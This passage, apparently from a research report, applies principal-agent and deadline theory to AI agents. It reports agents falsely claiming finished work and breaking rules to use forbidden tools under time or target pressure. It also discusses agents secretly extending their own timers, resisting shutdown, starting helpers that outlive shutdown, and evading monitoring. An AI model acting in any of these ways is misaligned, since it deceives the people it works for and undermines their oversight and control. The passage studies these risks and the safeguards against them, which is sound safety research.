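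The best-known experiment on deadlines, reported by Ariely and Wertenbroch in 2002, concerns self-control. People had three weeks to find errors in three dull texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and the third had only the final deadline. The group with evenly spaced deadlines did best, and the study became a standard argument for using deadlines to cure procrastination.

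Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the study with 124 people and found no such effect. They compared the groups on errors found, days late and money earned. In an analysis of variance, the *F* statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them, were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22 respectively, below the roughly 3.07 needed for significance. An almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave much the same result.

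The replication was inexact because the original authors no longer had the instructions. Participants worked online, and both the reward and the penalty were twice as large. Even the group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted only about half the texts, whereas the 2002 paper gives no sign that anyone dropped out. Hyndman and Bisin chose a sample large enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting effects of the original size, so a much smaller benefit remains possible. They also point out that the original averages do not fit the stated pay rule, under which many participants would have lost money.

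Two other experiments found that deadlines made people less likely to finish. Burger, Charness and Lynham offered people $95 for studying 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, compared with about 40 per cent when they had to meet weekly targets. In an earlier experiment by Bisin and Hyndman, people could not submit a task after its deadline, and fewer finished than without deadlines. They tended to start late and misjudge how hard the task was. A hard deadline can therefore lower the chance of completion among people too, though here because they misjudge the work rather than because they delay strategically.

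None of this tests strategic delay, because delay cost the participants money and gained them nothing. In the replication, a perfect text earned $20, and handing in a text a week late cost $14. In the terms of the models, *b* was negative once a text was late. There was also no principal trying to prevent a delay that the participants wanted. More than nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines chose a binding one for the first text, which suggests that they were trying to control themselves. The deadlines in the earlier models shorten delay by cutting off a benefit, so the failed replication is not evidence for or against that mechanism.

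### Payment rules and private tastes

Katolnik and Schöndube's manager prolongs a project because he or she enjoys running it, and no contract records that enjoyment. Evidence of such a motive would have to come from people who delay even though the payment rule gives them no reason to. Lorko and colleagues' flat-fee group comes closest, since its members earned the same whatever they did and had to stay in the laboratory until everyone had finished. They took about half a minute longer than the people paid for speed, but a wish to save effort explains that difference at least as well as enjoyment of ticking boxes.

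Money is enough to explain the delays in these field studies. The hospitals delayed to collect a known sum, the class-action lawyers to bill more hours, and the highway contractors to save on overtime. Einav and colleagues allow hospitals other aims in their model, but their example is concern for patients' health, not a wish to keep beds full. These studies therefore measure how people respond to a payment rule. A principal who can read the contract can often use that rule to predict who will delay and when. The same reasoning applies to an AI provider that bills by the token.

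None of the human studies varied what happened after the work ended, so their results cannot distinguish the value of keeping a particular task open from the value of having any work at all.

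## How AI agents respond to time limits

The hospitals and lawyers in those studies always knew the date. A language model has no internal clock, so an AI agent can respond to a deadline only if it can work out how much time has passed.

### Agents that cannot see the clock

The agent in the deadline example idles until 3.2 days remain and then starts work, so it has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that an agent without this knowledge cannot distinguish between situations that differ only in the time remaining, and that the end of the run seems to come at random.

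Suppose the agent in the example knows the length of the deadline but cannot see a clock, and must choose once between working throughout and idling throughout. With a six-day deadline, it values working at 2.4 and idling at 1.5, so it works from the first day and finishes in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for an agent that can time its start. With a twelve-day deadline, it values working at 2.5 and idling at 3.0, so it never starts. Shortening that deadline to eleven days would not change its choice, but shortening it to nine would make it work throughout.

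Language models have limited means of tracking time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could in theory estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written, if it knew its own writing speed. This covers only the time it spends writing. To tell how long it waited for new input, it has to rely on any time stamps in that input.

### Telling the agent how much time is left

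In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud at an ordinary pace. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4 per cent of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32 per cent when every message also gave the seconds remaining.

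When the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time, the same model closed at least 98 per cent of its deals, so the agents could already bargain. The countdown hardly changed the value of the offers, but it made the agents much more likely to accept them.

A repeated note that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency produced more deals than an exact countdown, although the note contained no number. Telling the agent to calculate the remaining time itself raised the deal rate from 2 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 43 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse.

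The benefit of the countdown also varied between models. Sehgal and colleagues compared ten configurations and found a statistically significant improvement in five. Some of the others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never reached a deal with or without the countdown, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of time.

Agents that can run commands can usually look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether such agents can work for a requested period. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including programming, office work and research tasks, and instructed agents to work for a full period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and each requested period was usually four times as long as the previous one.

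| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

The agents used different software to run commands, but this explains little of the gap. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software that Fable and Astra used on a subset of tasks, Astra still followed the requests far more closely than Fable.

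Even agents that track time well rely on outside cues. In a separate test, the agents estimated how long their own finished runs had taken. With the full record available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed time stamps and similar clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether agents consider how old their information is when deciding whether to look something up again. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents kept failing that test even when they had time stamps. A company that wants its deadline to affect an agent's work should therefore show the agent how much time remains and check that the agent acts on it.

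The agents also tended to overestimate how long new tasks would take them. Sol's forecasts were about three times its actual running times, and Fable's and Astra's were 1.3 to 1.4 times theirs. The agents gained nothing from a high forecast, so this is not evidence of strategic padding. But a company that used Sol's forecast as its deadline would give it about three times the time it needed, and an agent that benefited from keeping a task open could idle for the extra time.

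### Using up the time

Astra met its requested times partly by rechecking its work or waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra had tools and ended on time. In 11 of them, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in the other 14 it appeared to finish and then paused itself until the time was up.

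The agent was told to work for the full period, so although sleeping looks like concealed completion, the agent may have been trying to obey after it ran out of useful things to do. These runs show that Astra can hold a finished result until a set time, an ability an agent would need to delay strategically. They do not show that it would do so if the company asked for the result as soon as possible.

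Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over the shortest requested time for each task in 79 per cent of cases and stopped before the longest in 89 per cent. It used much more of the extra time on open-ended work, where there was always something to improve. For a task with a clear end, a longer deadline would probably add little delay.

The additional time often did little to improve scores. Scores were the same on the shortest and longest requests for nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher on the longest for only about a quarter. On one computer task, however, Fable scored 36 per cent with a 15-minute request and 100 per cent with a one-hour request.

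Agents can also lose time by reasoning too long before they act. Asked to take 75 seconds on one hard question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time, and answered after 15 minutes. In the negotiations run by Sehgal and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning for each message when its reasoning mode was on. This left time for only a few messages, and the model closed at most 3 per cent of its deals, compared with more than 30 per cent with the mode off.

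#### Explicit budgets

Several researchers try to prevent overruns by showing agents their budgets. The method in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) displays the number of tool calls used and remaining in every round. The method in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) deducts each token the agent writes from its budget and reports the balance after each step. It also requires the agent to announce how many tokens the next step will take.

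*BAGEN* (2026) asks an agent partway through a task whether it can still finish within its token limit. The agent gives a range for the tokens it still needs or answers "impossible". On the billing program, an honest answer would warn the company of an overrun early enough to help.

Training can improve an agent's response to a tighter limit. *Timely Machine* (2026) reduced time budgets by a quarter and found that models such as Qwen3-8B failed to adapt and ran out of time. TimelyLM-8B, trained to check the remaining time, adjusted its reasoning and finished more tasks. Among larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 made better use of the available time, while GPT-5.1 tended to save time by answering in a single round.

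### Stopping too early

A limit can also make an agent give up on work that it has room to finish. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, and the hardest version required 4,095. Every solution still fitted comfortably within the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take into account at once.

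Some models abandoned the puzzle because they expected to run out of tokens, which Igbinedion and colleagues call context anxiety. Context anxiety accounted for 73 per cent of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66 per cent of those by DeepSeek R1, but 11 per cent of those by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24 per cent, while the others underestimated them by about 19 per cent.

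The same perceived shortage of space made successful solutions 54 per cent longer rather than shorter. Igbinedion and colleagues reduced the problem by more than half by training the models further on solutions that showed no sign of this perception, so these failures came from a changeable habit rather than a lack of ability.

This resembles one case in Schiavone and colleagues' theory, in which an agent idles because too few steps remain for it to complete the task alone. A language model can make the same decision by mistake when it has plenty of room left. The puzzle results come from models that wrongly expected to hit a limit, so they do not show how models work when the context window really is nearly full.

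*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found a milder form of early action in models that can compact their context (replace earlier text with something shorter to free space). When the instructions told them to consider compacting only at 85 per cent of capacity, most waited until about then. Without that instruction, the median first compaction came at 29 per cent for Kimi and 16 per cent for Opus, both with a budget of 128,000 tokens. Early compaction can discard information the agent needs later. Models may compact early because developers train many of them to keep their context short.

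### Claiming to have finished

An agent can also appear to meet a deadline by reporting work it has not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files for faults, then checked which files each agent had opened. The study covered 1,140 reviews by 12 models. The files always fitted within the context window, and the agents faced no deadline or other pressure.

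In 68 per cent of the reviews, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. The agent claimed that the review was complete in 53 per cent of these cases and did not mention the gap in another 27 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was the most open about its gaps, but still gave a misleading account in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

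*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that 69 per cent of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent changed a form, checked that the program would build, and reported that all the changes were in place, although it had completed only part of the task.

When AI agents misreport their work, they seem mostly to overstate their success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the record failed to support nine final reports, all of which claimed success. It did not contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. An agent that wanted more time would have to understate its progress instead, by hiding a finished result or inventing a setback, as Feng and colleagues' contractor might. The agents in *AgentSWE* had no reason to want more time,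 so the pattern may not hold for agents that do.

False claims of completion make it harder for a company to measure the effect of deadlines. If a stricter deadline leads to more false claims, the average reported completion date gets earlier without any improvement in the work. The company therefore has to use its own tests to determine when the work was completed.

### Breaking rules under pressure

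*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents use a forbidden tool. Each agent had a task and two tools for it. The instructions prohibited one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so the agent could succeed only by breaking the rule. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In the version with time pressure, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

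| Model | Used the forbidden tool without pressure | Used it under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 82% |
| Average of 12 models | 19% | 46% |

When the researchers asked, the models almost always answered correctly that the tool was off limits. Time pressure had about the same effect as other kinds of pressure, such as financial losses or a shortage of resources.

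These figures probably overstate the effect of the deadline itself. An agent under pressure had up to 156 turns in which to break the rule, compared with 12 for an agent without pressure, and the permitted tool kept failing. Some agents might have switched tools after so many failures even without the messages. The messages about time also mentioned closer monitoring and growing losses from delay. However, many violations came immediately after a message, including more than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's, which suggests that the messages played some part.

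*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) offers a closer comparison, though only in a case study in which an agent found that no route satisfied its rules. When the instructions included urgent language, the agent began treating a firm rule as negotiable and broke it. Without that language, it explained that no permitted route existed and stopped.

Later studies apply pressure through performance targets. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents made business decisions in a simulated economy while their targets rose every ten periods, eventually beyond what they could reach lawfully. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to violations in 90 to 100 per cent of decisions within a single phase. Agents whose targets did not rise committed no violations, so the cause is clearer here than in PropensityBench. If deadlines work in the same way, a company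 that tightens them step by step may see no warning before the agent starts breaking rules.

Pressure does not necessarily improve results. *EAIR* (2026) placed several agents in a simulated business and varied the pressure to meet performance targets. The agents' combined payments exceeded the permitted total in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. They met the required level of service 7.3 per cent of the time in both conditions. The difference in violations is uncertain because each condition had only 30 runs.

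In the deadline example, the only harm a stricter deadline can do to the company is to make completion less likely. An agent that can break rules can also respond by breaking them, which is similar to choosing the faster and riskier method in Bonatti and colleagues' model. Completion rates may then not fall, even when the deadline leaves too little time for proper work.

### An experiment on delay for gain

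No agent in these studies gained anything from keeping its task open, so the studies cannot show whether AI agents delay in order to benefit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that tried to find out when their runs would end. These are believed to have been internal OpenAI runs. An agent could use the end time to plan a delay, but looking for it is not evidence that the agent delayed.

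A direct test would vary only the benefit of continuing. A researcher could have one agent repair the same program many times, with the same tests and a hard six-hour deadline each time. The researcher would instruct the agent to report as soon as the program passed the tests, and the software would display the remaining time at every step. The agent could also collect facts from an archive, a task described in the instructions as useful but less important than prompt delivery.

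The two groups of runs would differ in one line of a settings file that the agent reads at the start:

- In the first group, access to the archive ends when the agent reports completion.
- In the second, access continues until the six hours are over, whether or not the agent has reported.

The archive is equally attractive in both groups, but only the first group gives the agent a benefit that ends when it finishes the task. Stating the order of priorities would avoid the ambiguity that made the Palisade shutdown tests hard to interpret.

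In the first group, working more slowly would delay both the first version that passes all the tests and the agent's report that it has finished, while hiding a finished program would delay only the report. Excessive checking, loops and slow tools should affect both groups equally, so they would not explain a difference between the groups. The researcher would also need to confirm that the finished programs were equally good.

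Varying the number of facts available per minute would show whether delay grows with the benefit of delaying. As a check on the design, researchers should instruct the agent in some runs to value the facts above everything else. If even those agents report promptly when reporting closes the archive, the experiment cannot detect delay.

Finishing times vary so much that comparing them reliably takes many runs. If the completion rate is constant and few runs reach the deadline, about 33 runs per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the average time at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting an increase of a fifth would take about 470 runs per group. AgentTime ran each task only once per requested duration, so it had too few runs to measure such differences on a single task.

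The archive tests whether an agent responds to a benefit that the researcher supplies. To test whether the model delays for a benefit of its own, the researcher could remove the archive and vary only whether the agent gets another task after finishing. If the agent delayed in either comparison, the researcher could repeat that comparison with a three-hour deadline to see whether the stricter limit made the agent finish sooner or only made it complete fewer programs.

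## Where the analogy with managers and employees fails

Until someone runs such an experiment, predictions of delay by AI agents rest mainly on models that economists wrote for people and firms. In most of those models, work is a burden, the principal can pay for speed, and a single party gains or loses from the delay. Some of these assumptions fail for an AI agent, which makes delay less likely in some cases and more likely in others.

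### Effort

An AI agent does not get tired from hard work as an employee does, and someone else usually pays for the computation it uses. It then has no reason to delay just to save effort, which is the motive for delay in Mason and Välimäki's model.

An agent that benefits from continuing still delays, and the burden of effort has little effect on how long. In the deadline example, removing that burden would make the agent start work 3.5 days before the deadline instead of 3.2, and finish in 83 per cent of cases instead of 80.

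Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, treat computation as the AI agent's effort and assume that the agent maximises its payment minus the cost of computation. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. As preliminary evidence, they cite complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse at complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort level in the middle of the range.

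Those changes saved the provider computation, but the provider made them, so they are weak evidence of what the model prefers. They were also meant to make responses faster, so a provider that saves computation may deliver worse work sooner, which is a different problem from strategic delay.

Language models can take a cost of effort into account when a game assigns them one. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues had some models offer contracts and others choose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives over trust, and came closer to the theoretical prediction when they deliberated more. The experiment does not show whether effort has any cost to a model in ordinary work.

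### Pay and liability

An employer can offer a bonus for finishing early and expect an employee to want it. An AI agent receives no wage, so *w* stands for whatever its training has led it to pursue. The company can use Mason and Välimäki's payment, which falls over time, only if it controls something the agent acts to obtain.

Promising an agent a reward in its instructions may not be enough to motivate it. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, for 240 runs in all, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. When software allocated the agent's resources, success on the hardest group of tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. This improvement is not evidence of motivation, because more resources make an agent more capable whether or not they motivate it. The experiment did not measure whether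 agents finished as soon as they could.

Su proposes three conditions for a real incentive. The principal must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it, it must depend on verified results, and it must change what the agent can do or gain. A larger computing budget for the next task could meet all three, but an agent with no use for a larger budget would still have no reason to hurry.

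Limited liability applies more strictly to an AI agent than to most employees, because the agent has no savings or salary to lose. Its provider does have assets, so a contract can charge the provider for late work, as Minnesota's contracts charge road builders. Such charges help if the provider controls the agent's pace.

### Outside jobs and reputation

A good employee who finishes early can often move on to another job, which keeps the continuation benefit small. An AI instance is one running copy of a model with its own record of the task, and it usually cannot look for other work. If its run ends with the task and it values running, it has more to gain from delay than the employee does. As shown earlier, this gain disappears if the same instance gets another task.

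Madsen's consultant hopes to be hired again, so concern for reputation limits any delay. An instance that keeps no memory after the task has no such prospect. A reputation for slowness would harm the provider's sales, but this affects the agent only if the provider responds by changing the model or its settings.

Su would give an agent a lasting identity, with a performance record and permissions that it can earn or lose. This could discourage delay. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent gains 3 by stretching one task, and each later task it does promptly is worth 1. If the agent's discount factor is δ, all later tasks together are worth δ/(1 − δ). If the company always notices and replaces a slow agent, the agent does at least as well by being prompt when that value is at least 3, which requires a δ of at least 0.75. If the company notices only half the time, δ must be at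 least 0.86. Su proves a more general result of this kind, that better verification and larger bonuses lower the patience needed to sustain high effort.

A lasting identity also gives the agent more to lose from replacement. Su accepts that such a design has to limit incentives for self-preservation. A company that keeps an agent in service to discourage slow work could therefore give it a reason to resist shutdown.

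### Patience

Patience slows Mason and Välimäki's agent within a single task, because finishing tomorrow is almost as good as finishing today. Across many tasks it has the opposite effect, because a patient agent is more careful not to lose later work. An employer has to take an employee's patience largely as given, but the developer of an AI agent chooses a discount factor for training.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models with and without discounting later rewards. On average, the models trained with discounting were as accurate as the others and gave shorter answers. The comparison somewhat favours discounting, because the researchers reported only settings that had matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. *ProCredit* (2026) also found that discounting shortened agents' runs on both easy and hard tasks, and describes discounting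 as a tax on length.

These results concern the length of a model's work, not what it would give up for a later gain. A model may learn to write briefly and still wait for something valuable. A developer can therefore discourage slow habits in training, but cannot infer the agent's patience from the discount factor. The company with the billing program usually has no say in how the agent is trained.

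### Who loses when the task ends

An employee who prolongs a job personally benefits from the extra weeks. With an AI agent, the instance, the model and the provider may each lose something different when a task ends.

When a task ends, the instance may lose its accumulated context and its chance to keep running. The model loses little, since its weights remain and other instances continue to run. The provider may lose income from further tokens. An agent that cared about its own instance might therefore delay when one that cared about the model as a whole would not.

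Whether a threat of replacement works depends on what the agent values. Dismissal harms an employee, but shutting down one instance does not harm a model whose goal another instance can pursue equally well. Su represents replacement as a complete loss of continuity, with a discount factor of zero. This fits an agent that values its own memory and record, but not one that values only the result of the work.

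### Pausing, replacing and copying

Dismissing an employee halfway through a project is expensive, because the employee takes away knowledge that a successor has to rebuild. A company can pause an AI agent, save its files and context, inspect the work, and then resume the same run or give the saved files to a new instance.

Replacement can make a deadline much more effective. In the deadline example, an agent that expects a final extension of 3.2 days idles first and finishes in 80 per cent of cases. If the company instead gives the unfinished work to a fresh instance after the first 3.2 days, with another 3.2 days to finish, each instance works throughout its own period because its benefit ends there. The chance that one of them finishes rises to 96 per cent, with no idle time.

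Replacing an agent to prevent delay works only if the new instance can take over without losing time and the first instance does not value what its successor gains. An agent that values the model's continued operation, whichever instance is running, may treat replacement as a deadline extension. Pausing the agent has the same weakness if it expects the company to resume its run.

The company can also run two copies of the agent at once and reward only the first to finish. In the deadline example, an agent working alone is willing to idle because its continuation value can rise above 2, its net gain from seeing the task through. A rival working at the same rate might finish at any moment, which keeps that value below 1.25. The agent then does best to work from the first day, whatever the deadline. This holds for both copies, so neither idles.

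If the copies succeed independently, the race also cuts the average duration from two days to one, for the same total computation. But copies of one model may share blind spots and get stuck in the same place. They may also share a goal, and if each gains equally when either finishes, the race becomes the team problem described earlier, where an agent waits for others to do the work.

A company can also rerun a task from an earlier point. If the agent reports that a software conflict cost it two days, the company can start several copies from the version saved before the conflict. If all of them get past it within an hour, the company has reason to examine the report more closely. An employer can't do this with a human worker, who can't be returned to an earlier state. If the copies are also slow, that is weaker evidence that the delay was necessary, because all of them may have learned the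 same slow habit.

### Reading the record

Feng and colleagues' contractor can hide a setback because only the contractor sees the work. A company using an AI agent, by contrast, can record every command the agent runs and every file it saves. The company can also run its own tests on the latest version of the program each hour, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent to report that the program is finished. With these tests in place, the agent cannot hide a finished program unless it can keep that version somewhere the company does not test.

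Occasional checks may be enough to deter an agent from hiding a finished program. If the agent benefits by 0.25 per day, it gains 0.75 by hiding the program for three days. Checking 31 per cent of runs removes that gain if the company withholds the payment of 2.4 whenever it discovers the delay. Limited liability allows this penalty, but the company cannot impose it if the agent's only reward is that the program now works.

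Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues on choosing which work to inspect. A user wants the provider to use the best of three language models but sees only the answer. Measuring the answer's length is free, but judging its quality requires an expensive model. Under the best contract, the user paid 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid 47 cents for a good one. The user did 14 per cent better than under the best simpler contract. A company worried about delay could similarly examine only the records of unusually slow runs.

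*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why even a supervising AI may know less than the agent it supervises: each agent works from its own limited context, nobody can easily interpret a model's weights, and an agent may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. Reading an agent's record is most useful for establishing dated facts, such as when the tests first passed, and less useful for finding out why the agent kept working.

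### Where an AI agent is harder to supervise

An AI agent can produce work faster than people can check it. Sumner's agents saved so many changes in 11 days that one person, spending five minutes on each, would need about 68 eight-hour days to read them all. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that people who delegate programming to groups of agents do not intend to review the code line by line. Hidden effort is therefore at least as serious a problem with agents as with employees, even though agents leave better records.

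Tomašev and colleagues discuss this limit under the heading of span of control, the number of workers that one manager can supervise effectively. They expect monitoring to be easy for routine tasks, but suggest that checking critical work could cost so much that a human worker would be cheaper. A company can use other AI agents as reviewers, but then it needs a reason to trust their reports.

The agent may also be able to change how the company enforces its limit. An employee can ask for more time but usually cannot alter the date in the contract, whereas an AI agent with wide access to the company's computers might be able to change the timer or budget counter that is supposed to stop it. In the deadline example, ten more days are worth 3.7 to the agent and finishing the program earns it 2.4, so an agent that could secretly grant itself those days would have a stronger incentive to do that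 than to finish.

All the calculations with a hard deadline assume that this cannot happen. The company can make the assumption more realistic by running the timer on a system that the agent cannot reach.

### Training for indifference to run length

An employer can change an employee's contract but not what the employee enjoys. Developers shape an AI agent's preferences in training, so in principle they could remove the agent's benefit from continuing instead of offering a reward to offset it.

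Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes doing this by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of an agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some three-day runs to others and some six-day runs to others, but has no preference between any three-day run and any six-day run. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

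These preferences are unusual because no single scale of value can represent them. Suppose the agent could complete one program in three days, two programs in three days, or five programs in six days. It prefers the second option to the first but has no preference between either of them and the third. On a single scale, if both three-day options tied with the six-day option, they would also have to tie with each other. The preferences are therefore incomplete, so Thornley's Second Theorem does not apply to them.

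Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply neutrality. A neutral agent does not give anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. The proposal is meant as a safeguard in case an agent's goals are wrong, so it should work even for an agent that only wants to make paperclips.

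Neutrality would remove some strategic delay but not all of it. Applied to the billing program, the proposal has these consequences, which go beyond Thornley's own discussion:

- If completion ends the run and the agent can choose its exact length, it has no preference between finishing on the third day and on the sixth. It chooses at random, so the company waits 4.5 days on average.
- If a shutdown might come on any day, a neutral agent has a reason to finish early, because the program will then be complete if the shutdown comes soon. It ignores the fact that finishing may shorten its run.
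- If the agent runs for six days whatever happens, but loses access to an archive when it finishes, the early and late options have the same length. POST allows a preference between them, so the agent may still delay.

#### The experiments

The training method reduces an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses the same run length. The agent cannot see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as possible within it. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the method on simple agents that moved around a grid.

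In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more complex grid agents and to language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had influenced some of their results, so they reran the language-model tests. The paper's corrected figures cover four models.

In the main test, a model might have a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with work that scores 3 out of 10, and a 35 per cent chance of a later one, with work that scores 9. It can spend time raising the chance of the later shutdown to 75 per cent, but this lowers both scores by 2. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model declines because its work would be worse whichever shutdown occurs.

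The table gives the share of answers in which the model paid to influence the shutdown. Ordinary training rewarded only the score. In the second test, the possible gain in expected score was small.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
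| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training had a clear effect, but every model still paid for a longer run in about two thirds or more of its answers on the main test. Cullen and colleagues added the second test after noticing that the effect was largest when little was at stake, so it is weaker confirmation than a test planned in advance. It still helps answer the objection that training merely made the answers more random, because randomness alone would push the shares towards 50 per cent, and two fell below that.

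The models made choices in short written scenarios and did not do the work. The longer run also produced a better result for the user, so a model that gave something up for it may have been trying to help. The tests measure willingness to prolong a run for a higher score, whereas strategic delay prolongs a task without improving the work.

#### Objections

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents less useful, because a longer run is often better for the people they serve. In one of the training prompts, for example, an agent can score 5 in a short run or 9 in a long one. An agent that wants the best result takes the long run, while a perfectly neutral one chooses each half the time and averages 7. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the longer run could be better by any amount.

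Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each run length, which excludes this loss, and they acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because once a shutdown is possible at any time, they stop choosing lengths at random and try to do well at every length. Nobody has yet tested this on realistic work. A company could also avoid much of the loss by choosing the run length for the agent, though it might choose badly.

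Another objection is that a neutral agent might start other agents that keep running after it is shut down. A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST gives no guarantee against this. It adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not use extra resources to hide its helpers from people who might shut it down.

Incomplete preferences may also make an agent vulnerable to a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider keeping to such a plan irrational, but a developer only needs it to be possible.

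The proposal would fail as a safeguard if reliable neutrality is as hard to instil as good goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a developer can observe the length of a run and reward it accurately. The changes on the main test were too modest to settle whether it is.

### What agency theory can say about AI

The economist Robin Hanson drew on decades of economic research on delegation to criticise a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson read it as a prediction of enormous agency rents, which are what agents gain beyond the least they would have accepted for the work. He argued that the research gives no reason to expect rents that large.

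In 2020, Carlier and Davidson argued that the agency literature provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. The scenario does not require unusual rents, because AI systems could gain ordinary ones and later use them to acquire power. Agency models measure what an agent earns but do not cover what it does with those earnings.

Carlier and Davidson also considered accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody had foreseen. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude such accidents from the start and cannot be used to show that the danger is small. Carlier and Davidson also had more general doubts about agency models, because they found only two in which the principal is less able to reason than the agent, the results often depend on small details, and most models assume that someone can enforce the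 contract. They still thought that new models could help estimate the rents of AI agents.

Wei Dai questioned their claim that imperfect monitoring guarantees a rent, and they weakened it to say that AI agents *could* earn one. With a constant payment of 12, the agent in Mason and Välimäki's model expects to gain 10.55 from the project. If the agent had money, the principal could charge it that amount in advance and leave it with no rent. The rent therefore depends on limited liability as well as hidden effort, and an AI agent without assets meets both conditions.

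Another critic replied that ordinary employers often do not know what their employees can do, so models that ignored this would already have failed to explain ordinary delegation. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had consulted expected little from adding this ignorance to the models, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. The critic countered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. A third reply was that the "contract" with an AI is the motivation its developers give it, which no court needs to enforce. This assumes training produces the intended motivation.

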